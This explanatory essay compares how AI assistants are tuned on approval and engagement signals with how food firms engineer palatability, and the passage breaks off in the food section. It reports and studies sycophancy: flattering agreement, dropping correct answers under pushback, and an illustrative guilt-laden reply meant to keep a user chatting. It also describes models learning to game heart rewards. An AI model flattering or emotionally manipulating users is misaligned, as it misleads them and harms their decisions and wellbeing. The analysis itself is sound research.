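# Commercial engagement optimization and sycophantic AI assistants: a comparison with palatability engineering in food

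## How foods and AI assistants are tuned to what people like

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to write code and look things up, and increasingly to get help with relationship troubles, moral dilemmas and hard decisions, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*. The companies that build assistants adjust them using preference signals, which are any records of what people like or choose, such as a thumbs-up, a vote for one answer over another, or a return visit the next day.

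Food manufacturers have worked in a similar way for much longer. They test recipes on tasters, keep the versions people like and track what sells. Critics of the industry argue that the resulting foods pleased buyers but harmed their health. Critics of AI companies now argue that tuning assistants to win approval leads to flattery and emotional manipulation. Both groups claim that a product people like while using it can leave them worse off over months or years.

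### How a food firm tunes a recipe

A firm developing a new yogurt might make several versions that differ in sugar, thickness or flavoring, and give consumers small portions to score. They usually score each one on a nine-point liking scale, which has been the most common test of consumer acceptance for 75 years, according to *The Hedonext® Method* (Guinard, Menezes Ayres and colleagues, 2026). *Adding Value to Bycatch Fish Species Captured in the Portuguese Coast*, a study of new fish products, used a typical test sheet. Ninety people rated each product from 1, "extremely unpleasant", to 9, "extremely pleasant", and then marked on a five-point scale how likely they were to buy it. A firm may also ask people to compare two versions side by side and say which they prefer. It then launches the winning version and learns from sales whether it chose well.

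Liking a food in a taste test often did not lead people to buy it. Kytö (2020), in *From purchase intention to purchase behavior*, cites an estimate that 70% to 80% of new grocery products fail. Kytö's own experiments used two dairy snacks and asked people what they had bought in the month after the test. Blind-tasting scores predicted those purchases poorly. Intention to buy and willingness to recommend predicted them better, as long as people had both tasted the product and seen its brand and packaging. A firm that adjusts its products to increase sales is therefore optimizing for much more than taste.

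The best-known idea in tuning taste is the bliss point, the level of an ingredient, such as sugar, at which people like a food most. Howard Moskowitz, the food scientist most associated with the term, explained it to Retro Report, a documentary producer, with about eight sugar solutions of different strengths. Each taster gives every solution one score for sweetness and another for how much they like it.

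Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, ran almost exactly this test on 148 young adults, with plain water and seven strengths of sugar water. Perceived sweetness rose with every step in concentration. But for half of the people they could classify, liking rose to a peak, called the bliss point, at about 8.6 grams of sugar (roughly two teaspoons) per 100 milliliters, then fell to near neutral for the strongest solution.

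The other half had no peak in the middle. About 32% of participants generally liked stronger solutions more, and about 18% liked them less. Moskowitz ran into the same problem in commercial work and looked for groups of people with different bliss points, which is one reason a single brand of pasta sauce comes in dozens of versions. The figure for sugar water also does not apply directly to soft drinks. Commercial drinks contain more sugar than the peak in this test, and Iatridi and colleagues caution that other flavors can strengthen or weaken the sweetness people perceive.

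### How an AI company tunes an assistant

To make an assistant, a company first pretrains a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The base model can continue a document but is not yet much good at answering questions. The company then fine-tunes it on example answers written by people or existing models. Next, the company uses reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes answers to prompts, the company's system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

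Where the ratings derive from human judgments, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its classic form, paid raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Raters cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so the company trains a second model to predict their choices. This is the reward model. A common version gives each answer a score *r* and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

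P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by one point, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' votes as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning as the canonical recipe, though developers now add other stages around it. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, RLHF is one of several stages, and an existing open reward model scored all the answers instead of human raters, with a deduction for length. The developers had to leave out prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an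 answer had followed them. A reward model only estimates what people would prefer, so its errors also shape what the assistant learns.

Commercial assistants usually train on several reward signals at once. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answers. Developers can raise or lower the weight on user approval, much like the amount of sugar in a recipe. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a reward for answers likely to receive a heart, or "Love" reaction, from users. They tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for this reward. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at 0.1 and by 16% at 0.3.

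Before release, staff test the new model and try it out themselves. The company then runs an A/B test, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions and comparing their behavior and ratings. If the new version does well, everyone gets it, and the company can use their reactions in the next round. The cycle is quick. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Test users liked one from April 2025, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

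### What the signals leave out

The main signals have close counterparts in food testing, and each leaves something out.

| Preference signal | What it records | Food counterpart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' comparisons | Which of two answers a hired reader prefers | Paired taste test | What happens to a person who acts on the answer |
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts | The reaction of users who choose to press a button | Liking score | Everyone who presses nothing, and any later change of mind |
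| Side-by-side votes | Which of two answers users pick for their own question | Paired taste test | Whether the chosen answer proved right |
| Return visits | Whether a user comes back after a day or a month | Repeat purchase | Whether benefit, habit or dependence brought them back |

Some of these gaps exist from the start. *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* points out that a choice between two products does not show how much anyone likes either. Similarly, a rater who picks the less bad of two poor answers leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two good ones. Users also put a heart on only roughly 0.1% of the Meta assistant's messages, mostly in emotional or personal conversations, so a reward for hearts gives a lot of influence to a small and unusual set of messages.

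The larger gap is one of time, because tasters score a sip and raters score an answer before either has had any consequences. *How we learn to like* collects food experiments in which first impressions did not last. The sweetest soda lost the most liking after people drank it repeatedly, and a less salty bread overtook the initial favorite. However, *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food* found five different patterns over time, and products that people liked extremely at the outset tended to stay liked. *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls* notes that a small serving in a laboratory cannot represent the whole experience, and firms can catch some of these shifts by sending products home with people. But home tests still measure liking, not health effects such as changes in blood pressure.

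For assistants, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between how users rate a chatbot right away and how they rate it once they know the outcome. In the study, 200 people shopped in a simulated store with a chatbot's help, each with a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution. One chatbot had been trained on ratings given right after the conversation. Its users rated it 3.74 out of 5 on the spot, but 2.65 after learning whether the product met their requirement. Its regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item, was 0.64. A second chatbot had been trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. It scored about the same on the spot (3.69) but 3.71 afterwards, with a regret rate of 0.23. People gave these ratings, but a language model stood in for the raters during training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap is in commercial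 products.

Companies could in principle train on later outcomes instead, but these take time to appear, are rare in the data and are hard to trace to any one answer. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore comes to rely on whatever signal is plentiful, usually approval in the moment.

### Warmth, sycophancy and emotional manipulation

Approval can reward quite different behaviors, some of them harmless. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I'm putting my savings into my cousin's restaurant on Friday. I haven't seen the accounts, but it feels right."

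Warmth is a matter of tone, so a warm assistant can offer sympathy along with the advice the user needs. It might reply, "It's a lot of money, and it's family, so of course this is on your mind. I'd ask to see the accounts before signing."

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation where the facts or the user's interests call for correction or doubt. A sycophantic assistant might answer the same message in much the same tone but without the warning: "Trust that feeling. You obviously have good instincts, and family won't let you down." In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define sycophancy more broadly, as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. An assistant can also be sycophantic without being warm, for example by dropping a correct answer in one flat sentence as soon as the user objects.

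Emotional manipulation is influence that bypasses the user's judgment and uses guilt, fear of loss, attachment or similar feelings to serve the provider's aim. Suppose the user now writes, "Thanks, I'm off to call my cousin," and the assistant answers, "You're leaving already? I thought tonight was about us." The reply makes leaving feel unkind without agreeing with anything or praising anyone, and the provider gains if the user stays.

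A rise in ratings does not show which of these a company has produced. When Han and colleagues trained a model to get more hearts, the clearest change was a more positive, bubbly tone, which on its own is warmth. But their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it offered little protection against false answers given in a cheerful tone.

### Ratings and time spent

Tuning for ratings also differs from tuning for engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. In Meta's live A/B test, for example, the version with the highest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but it also said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model had learned to end conversations. A company that wanted longer sessions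 would probably have rejected that version.

Chai, a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character), trained for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model built from signs of engagement in users' chats, such as whether they sent another message. Such a reward gives a model no credit for ending a conversation well. The app generated several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention, the share of people who come back, rose by more than 30%.

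Return visits are also a separate measure from minutes of use. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tuned Ash, a mental-health chatbot, on a mix of predicted user behaviors that included coming back. In a live test, more users returned, but active minutes stayed the same. That could well be a good result for a support tool.

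Ratings and engagement are related, though, so flattery can't be blamed only on the first and manipulation only on the second. At Meta, people who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding only users' agreement with the chatbot produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from rewarding their full mix of 26 signals. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the users were disclosing less, although a company tracking these measures could think they felt better.

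Food firms and AI companies clearly both tune their products to what people like. People disagree about whether this makes assistants harmful to long-term welfare in the way critics say it did food. If it does, they also disagree about which of the measures tried on food, such as taxes, bans, reformulation targets, labels and lawsuits, could work on an assistant.

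## The view that commercial incentives produce flattering assistants

Critics who compare assistants with junk food argue that a company can end up with a flattering assistant without wanting to harm anyone, just by giving people what they respond to and earning money when they come back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." They describe "perverse incentives", because users prefer the behavior that companies would have to remove.

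Anderson and colleagues compare assistants with the people we trust for advice. A good parent refuses some requests for candy, and a good mentor says when an idea is bad. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. Huffington (2026) makes the food comparison most explicitly in *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*, writing that sycophantic AI is "ultraprocessed information", which tastes great but does not nourish. Huffington also writes that for AI "the point is endless engagement". That is too strong as a general claim, since the Meta model trained to earn heart reactions from users learned to say goodbye more often.

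State attorneys general allege that the flattery is deliberate. The Florida Attorney General (2026), who sued OpenAI in June, called sycophancy a "design feature" of ChatGPT. According to Benzinga, a financial news outlet, the state argues that affirming users deepens their emotional dependence and encourages them to pay, and that this also gives OpenAI more training material and a higher valuation.

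### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these critics' claims make an argument with five steps:

1. A company earns more when people use its assistant more.
2. In the moment, users reward validation.
3. Training makes whatever users reward more common.
4. The cost of unwarranted validation comes later and is hard to trace to any one answer.
5. A company that holds back loses users to one that doesn't.

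All five depend on how people and companies actually behave, so evidence could overturn any of them.

How closely a company's revenue follows use depends partly on what it charges for. Anderson and colleagues point to usage-based pricing and retention targets, which reward more conversation even when the user would be better off with less. A flat monthly fee gives a company reason to keep its subscribers but less reason to prolong each chat, since long chats cost money to run.

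Cheng and colleagues found experimental evidence that users like validation. People rated sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to come back. As in taste tests, these are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than observed behavior.

Reinforcement learning is designed to make highly rewarded answers more likely. It is unclear whether the combined rewards that companies use still favor validation, since raters also like correct answers and a company can penalize flattery directly.

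The claim about delayed harm combines two ideas, that validation is harmful and that the harm is hard to trace. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make a good case that tracing is hard. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may sound kind and plausible, so a reviewer who checked replies one at a time would pass them all, but the person may gradually stop considering other explanations. If they end up isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or isolation may have led them to the assistant. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens, and the difficulty of detecting a harm isn't evidence that the harm exists.

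At least one experiment suggests that sycophancy need not distort people's choices overall. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people worked on a range of decision tasks with a measurably sycophantic chatbot, but talking to it made their behavior less polarized on average, across people and tasks.

The claim that a company loses users by making its assistant less flattering has the least evidence. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy, but they compared replies rather than competing companies. People also choose an assistant for its price, its speed and whether the code it writes runs.

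### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Let s be how much an assistant flatters people, and suppose that

approval = 10s − s²

welfare = 4s − s²

Approval is how much users like the assistant while using it, and welfare is how well they fare over the following months.

| Flattery (s) | Approval | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 |
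| 5 | 25 | −5 |
| 6 | 24 | −12 |

As s rises, approval changes at a rate of 10 − 2s, so it peaks at s = 5, a bliss point for flattery. Welfare changes at a rate of 4 − 2s, so it peaks at s = 2. A company that maximizes approval picks s = 5, where users' welfare is −5, lower than with no flattery at all. At s = 2, their welfare would be 4.

Approval is almost flat near its peak, so a small reduction in flattery barely lowers it. Moving from 5 to 4 lowers approval by one point out of 25 and raises users' welfare by five points. Moving from 5 to 2 lowers approval by nine points. How many users the company would lose depends on how readily they switch assistants. If everyone moves to whichever assistant they like slightly more, a one-point drop in approval could lose the company all of them. If most people stay put, the company can do them a lot of good and lose few users.

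The model describes real assistants only if people like flattery up to a point and then tire of it, and if a little flattery does some good. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when an assistant affirmed them too much and again when it turned cold, which fits a peak in between. The second condition is plausible if s includes ordinary encouragement. If s covered only sycophancy in the strict sense, where the user needs correction or doubt, even a little would probably reduce welfare.

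Most importantly, welfare must peak at a lower level of flattery than approval does. In the model, approval exceeds welfare by 6s, so the more an assistant flatters, the more its ratings overstate how much it helps people. Without that gap, the company's choice would also be best for users. Nobody can tell from a rating how large the real gap is, but it is probably much smaller for a request to fix a spreadsheet than for a request for advice about a marriage.

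The argument also depends on the company caring only about approval. If it gave welfare a weight of w and approval a weight of 1 − w, it would choose s = 5 − 3w. A welfare weight of one third would raise welfare to zero, and a weight of one half would raise it to 1.75. But the company would first need a way to measure welfare.

Finally, users must keep using an assistant that leaves them at −5.

### Why people overuse things

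Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate how this could happen with an example about a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

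Their model splits the user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post or video and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, it still wants another with probability q. The impulsive self carries on after any item with probability p, even if the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after food that is hard to stop eating. For someone who chooses to use the platform, the expected results are

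session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the extra items they consumed after they had had enough.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. With no moreishness (p = 0), people view two items on average and gain 4. At p = 0.5 they view three and gain 3, and at p = 0.8 they view six and gain nothing. Above p = 0.8, the reflective self expects a loss and stays away, so a platform that kept raising p would see session length rise to six items and then suddenly drop to zero. The platform could also have reached six items with p = 0, by offering material that held people's real interest for longer (q = 5/6). Users would then have gained 12 instead of nothing, so session length alone does not distinguish the two cases.

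The platform in this model tries to make users happy, with no intent to exploit them, but fails because it assumes their behavior shows what they want. This strengthens the critics' argument in one way, since a charity that tuned an assistant on user behavior could make the same mistake. It also means that removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement leaves users close to their best outcome if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything on it has roughly equal value. They also suggest prompting users to take a break, to tell whether a platform is more like chips or salad. If many users leave right after the prompt, they were probably staying out of impulse.

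If users of the flattering assistant could foresee their losses as well as the reflective self does, they would leave once welfare fell below zero. The company would therefore stop at s = 4, where approval is 24 and welfare is zero. But people may find flattery harder to recognize than a chip habit. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and someone who mistakes flattery for impartial advice has no reason to quit. The harm can also be quite different from the lost time in the Kleinberg model, since a single flattering answer about a cousin's restaurant could cost someone their savings.

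### Costs to a later self

Economists call harm that people do to their later selves an internality. The term is modeled on externality, which is harm to other people, such as that from factory smoke. If approval in the toy model is what users enjoy now, the internality is the gap of 6s. At s = 5, users enjoy 25 points now and lose 30 later.

The usual case for letting buyers choose for themselves assumes that they consider how their choices will affect them later. Internalities, the harms to their future selves that people overlook, weaken that assumption, which is why they feature in arguments for taxing sugary drinks. They also raise the question of which of a person's wishes should count. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the wishes a person holds on reflection should. A regulator who did the same could overrule people who enjoy an agreeable chatbot and accept the consequences. The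 opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose avoids some of this difficulty, because people could decide in advance whether they want an assistant that pushes back, and could still overrule it.

Flattery can create externalities too. When an assistant persuades a user that they have nothing to apologize for, the friend who deserved the apology bears part of the harm. The user might be content for years, so a measure of users' welfare alone could miss this harm.

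### The comparison with social media feeds

Social media companies have for years tuned their feeds to increase engagement, and many critics think AI assistants are moving toward the same practice. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got people to stop using social media. Those people seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

Li and colleagues describe feeds and assistants as working in a similar loop. The system records what a person does, infers something about them, adapts what it presents and records the next reaction. A feed mostly learns from people's choices among existing posts. People tell an assistant in their own words what they want or fear. The assistant can ask for more detail and write a reply for that one person, and if its memory is on, it can use the same details weeks later. Kleinberg and colleagues compared platforms to a host who can bioengineer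 chips to maximize how many you eat. The comparison fits a system that writes each reply from scratch even better than one that picks from existing posts. But Li and colleagues offer the idea that assistants create a tighter loop only as a hypothesis, and they have no measurements showing that assistants affect people more than feeds do.

The evidence from social media is also mixed. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which more social media use went with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little or no difference for the rest. Assistants may also take up less of people's time than social media does. OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and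 lied to adults*). That doesn't look much like scrolling an endless feed, though a small group could still be talking to ChatGPT for hours despite the low average.

Social media also offers some evidence on whether companies fear holding back alone. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every US state and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The measures applied only to Meta, and Levy reported that it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. When eight states sued OpenAI in October, it too called for industry-wide policies. Companies would say this if they expected to lose users by holding back alone, but they might also say it to spread the blame or delay their own changes.

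## The view that users and markets limit flattery

On this view, a company loses users when its assistant flatters them too much, while critics assume it loses them when the assistant becomes less flattering. People who use an assistant for work need correct answers. A programmer whose assistant praises broken code finds out when the program crashes, and may switch. A flat fee also weakens the incentive to prolong conversations, because a subscriber who chats all night uses more computing power without paying more. Critics also count as flattery some cases where the assistant agrees with people who are right.

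### Adding lost customers to the toy model

The company in the toy model chose its level of flattery, s, to maximize approval alone. Now suppose that harmed users eventually leave. The company then has a selfish reason to care about welfare, and it maximizes

approval + λ × welfare = (10 + 4λ)s − (1 + λ)s²

Here λ (lambda) is how much a point of users' welfare is worth to the company, compared with a point of approval. This total changes at a rate of 10 + 4λ − 2(1 + λ)s, which is zero when

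s = (5 + 2λ) / (1 + λ)

| λ | Flattery the company picks | Users' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

As λ grows, s approaches 2, the best level for users. So two people could accept the model and still disagree about whether flattery is a problem if one thinks λ is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 5.

For λ to be large, harmed users must notice the harm, blame the assistant and stop using it. Suppose λ would be 2 if they all did. If only half notice, half of those blame the assistant and half of those leave, λ falls to 0.25. The company then picks s = 4.4, and users' welfare is about −1.8.

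*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which users pay an AI service in each period but can't see how carefully it checks its answers. After a false answer, the user always sees the bad outcome and leaves. The service therefore has a reason to check, as long as the price is high enough to make future payments worth protecting. This model reasonably describes someone buying code that either runs or doesn't. It fits much less well when an assistant tells someone that their sister was in the wrong, since there may never be an obvious bad outcome.

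λ probably varies a lot between uses, then, even within one company. An assistant can also behave differently from one topic to the next, so pressure from programmers might do little for people who ask about their marriages.

### Whether users notice and leave

Some users clearly notice flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for 73 terms related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. They read and coded posts to find common themes, and used word lists to estimate how often each theme came up.

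Users spotted flattery by recognizing stock praise at the start of answers, putting the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or rewording a question to see whether the answer flipped. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported all of them. The same person set up instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, and reported switching to Grok, a competing assistant. About 8% of the discussions were about custom instructions for reducing flattery. Other users skimmed past the compliments or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

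But the study can't show how common this is among ordinary users. People who never notice flattery don't post about it, and Noshin and colleagues point out that Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology. The search terms included broad words such as "conversation" and "letter", so the percentages are very rough. About 9.5% of discussions were negative about sycophancy or related behavior, and about 10% were positive. The study also didn't track whether the people who said they had quit stayed away. Users can also notice flattery late. One had been sure that a project would succeed because of ChatGPT's praise, and lost all motivation to continue after learning how little the praise meant.

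Experiments give the market view some support, but they also suggest that accuracy can reduce users' approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model: one with no special instructions, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and one told to put accuracy first. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the unmodified model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* likewise found that people did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot to a standard one.

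However, people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, though, it was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the unmodified model. Since both versions ran on the same model, the unmodified one probably scored lower because it gave way more often, not because it lacked knowledge. If customers strongly punished this behavior, a commercial model would probably show less of it by default.

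Trying the alternatives doesn't always put people off flattery either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with about a third expected by chance. They chose it mostly because it seemed to understand them, and were no more likely than those who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice. The study also found that sycophantic AI made contact with other people feel harder. Users might easily blame their friends for that, in which case it adds nothing to λ.

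OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 was a rough test of how users respond to less flattery. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that the new model was much less sycophantic. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users. But Turley said that overall use was still growing, which suggests that most people did not leave when the flattery declined. He spoke only days after the launch, and GPT-5 was also more capable, so this is weak evidence of what reducing flattery alone would do.

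More competition won't necessarily limit flattery. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives a formal example in which a strong new model becomes available, every platform adopts it, and users with less common tastes end up worse off. If people who want blunt advice are a minority, the market might underserve them in the same way.

### Subscriptions, computing costs and advertising

Turley also told Heath that OpenAI had no "particular incentive" to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT, because the product was free and people subscribed if they liked it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) similarly argues that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that people who get real help will subscribe long term.

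This is a good argument against the idea that every AI company wants endless conversations, but a weaker one against the idea that companies want people to feel attached. On a flat fee, the most profitable subscriber is someone who rarely sends a message but would never cancel. Five minutes of reassurance a day could be enough to keep them, and costs little to provide. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats return visits as evidence of usefulness, which they may not be.

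Advertising weakens the argument further. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said in October 2024 that ads "fundamentally misalign" users' incentives with the company's. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of ads on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. More expensive plans stayed ad-free. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries.

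When ads appear at the bottom of answers, each additional answer can carry another ad, so a longer chat makes money whenever an ad earns more than the answer costs to produce. Ad revenue is still fairly small. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. OpenAI projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so even the holiday peak is less than a tenth of that, although the annual rate of ad revenue had tripled since August.

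OpenAI says that it does not optimize for time spent and that ads do not influence answers. Its January plan also kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Under that rule, a long night of talking about depression would bring in no ad revenue directly, which counts in the company's favor, though the user might come back the next day to ask about headphones and see ads then. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about the ads, but trust is a poor test for flattery because people who take flattery for honest advice may still trust the assistant.

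### When agreement is right

If the user planning to invest in a cousin's restaurant had read the accounts and found them healthy, "that sounds like a reasonable plan" might be the best answer. A measure that counts all agreement as sycophancy would mark that answer as a failure. The same problem affects claims about what people reward, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that raters often preferred validation most strongly where agreement was appropriate.

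Critics can accept this and still object to an assistant that agrees by default. If users are right 80% of the time, an assistant that always agrees will also be right 80% of the time, but users learn nothing from its agreement, because it would have agreed even if they were wrong. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that people may discount such agreement, much as an employer discounts a perfect transcript from a college where everyone gets A's. Flattery would then mislead fewer people, but sincere praise would also lose its value.

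### Where the food comparison may fail

Unlike a sugary drink, a flattering assistant can still tell users something useful, such as a tax deadline or a risk they had overlooked. This information may do more good than the flattery does harm, as it seemed to in the experiment where a sycophantic chatbot made choices less polarized. Critics reply that food also mixes good and bad. A sweetened breakfast cereal may contain fiber and vitamins, but people still have reason to want less sugar in it.

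Users can also tell an assistant how to behave, which they can't do with a soda. The accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini differed from the default only in its written instructions. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, simple guardrails cut average sycophancy by 60.9% on prompts where users sought validation of an inflated view of themselves. So the behavior is easy to change for someone who wants to change it, but a person who is sure they are a genius has little reason to ask for less praise and can just as easily ask for more. Some of the Reddit users also felt that the available settings made the model less intelligent.

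The effects of flattery differ between people and topics. In the Gemini audit, sycophancy scores averaged 3.27 for those self-inflating prompts and 1.72 for unethical proposals. The same kind words might steady a grieving person and encourage a reckless investor. This variation makes a single limit on flattery hard to defend. But people also respond differently to food (sugar is a bigger problem for someone with diabetes), and the variation could equally be a reason to focus on the riskiest topics.

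The most important difference may be that flattery has no bodily intake to measure. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a drink without knowing who will drink it, but measuring the flattery in "trust that feeling" requires knowing whether the feeling is sound. Benchmarks can estimate how often a model agrees with users or abandons correct answers, but there is no agreed way to combine these two behaviors into one measure or convert them into harm. Sugar also has the same calories whether or not people know it is there, whereas people who recognize flattery can ignore it. That helps only the people who recognize it, and the difficulty of measuring a dose is more of a problem for setting a tax or legal limit than for the claim that flattery does harm.

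### The objection to paternalism

Even if flattery harms some people, adults may be entitled to choose it. In the Reddit discussions, people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation said that ChatGPT's validation helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis. Commenters argued about a divorcing woman who had found its support helpful although it never challenged her. One replied that strangers couldn't know what she needed. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, and prefer tools that users control and assistants that adapt to context.

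Some of these benefits don't require sycophancy. An assistant that tells someone who describes real abuse that it was abuse is correct, and it can comfort someone in a crisis without flattering them. The testimony also relies on users' own judgments of how much they were helped, which is the kind of evidence that critics distrust. Dismissing it would still be arrogant, particularly since nobody else has better access to what these people went through.

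The objection applies much more strongly to a ban on agreeable assistants than to a more candid default that adults can switch off. A company has to choose some default anyway. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people affected by the flattery, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

### Factual questions that divide the two views

- How often do users recognize flattery when it concerns something they badly want to be true?
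- When flattery harms someone, how often do they blame the assistant, and how often do they then leave?
- How many users would a company lose by making its assistant less flattering, with price and ability unchanged?
- Does demand for correct answers at work also make assistants more candid about personal matters?
- How much more does a company earn from extra messages and return visits, on tiers with ads and on tiers without them?
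- How much of the agreement that users get from assistants is agreement with people who are wrong?
- For which people and topics does the useful information in a flattering answer outweigh the flattery?
- Do the people who most need an assistant to push back ever ask it to?
- Do people learn to discount flattery over months of use, or come to depend on it?

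## What food firms optimized and whether taste caused the harm

Food firms put great effort into taste, but taste may explain much less of the harm than critics suggest when they compare AI assistants with junk food. These critics usually assume that firms made food tastier, that people ate more as a result, and that the extra eating harmed them. In the most careful experiments, however, people ate hundreds of extra calories a day when given food that they did not rate as clearly more pleasant.

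### How Moskowitz tuned a recipe

A sugar-water test varies one ingredient, but the many ingredients in a soda or pasta sauce affect one another, so Howard Moskowitz varied several at once. He told CNN that a careful developer makes the combinations, tests them on people and builds a mathematical model of how the ingredients interact. The bliss point is the highest point on the resulting curve.

Suppose tasters' average liking for a soda with c units of cherry and v units of vanilla fits this formula, which uses invented numbers:

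liking = 3 + 3c + 3v − c² − v² − cv

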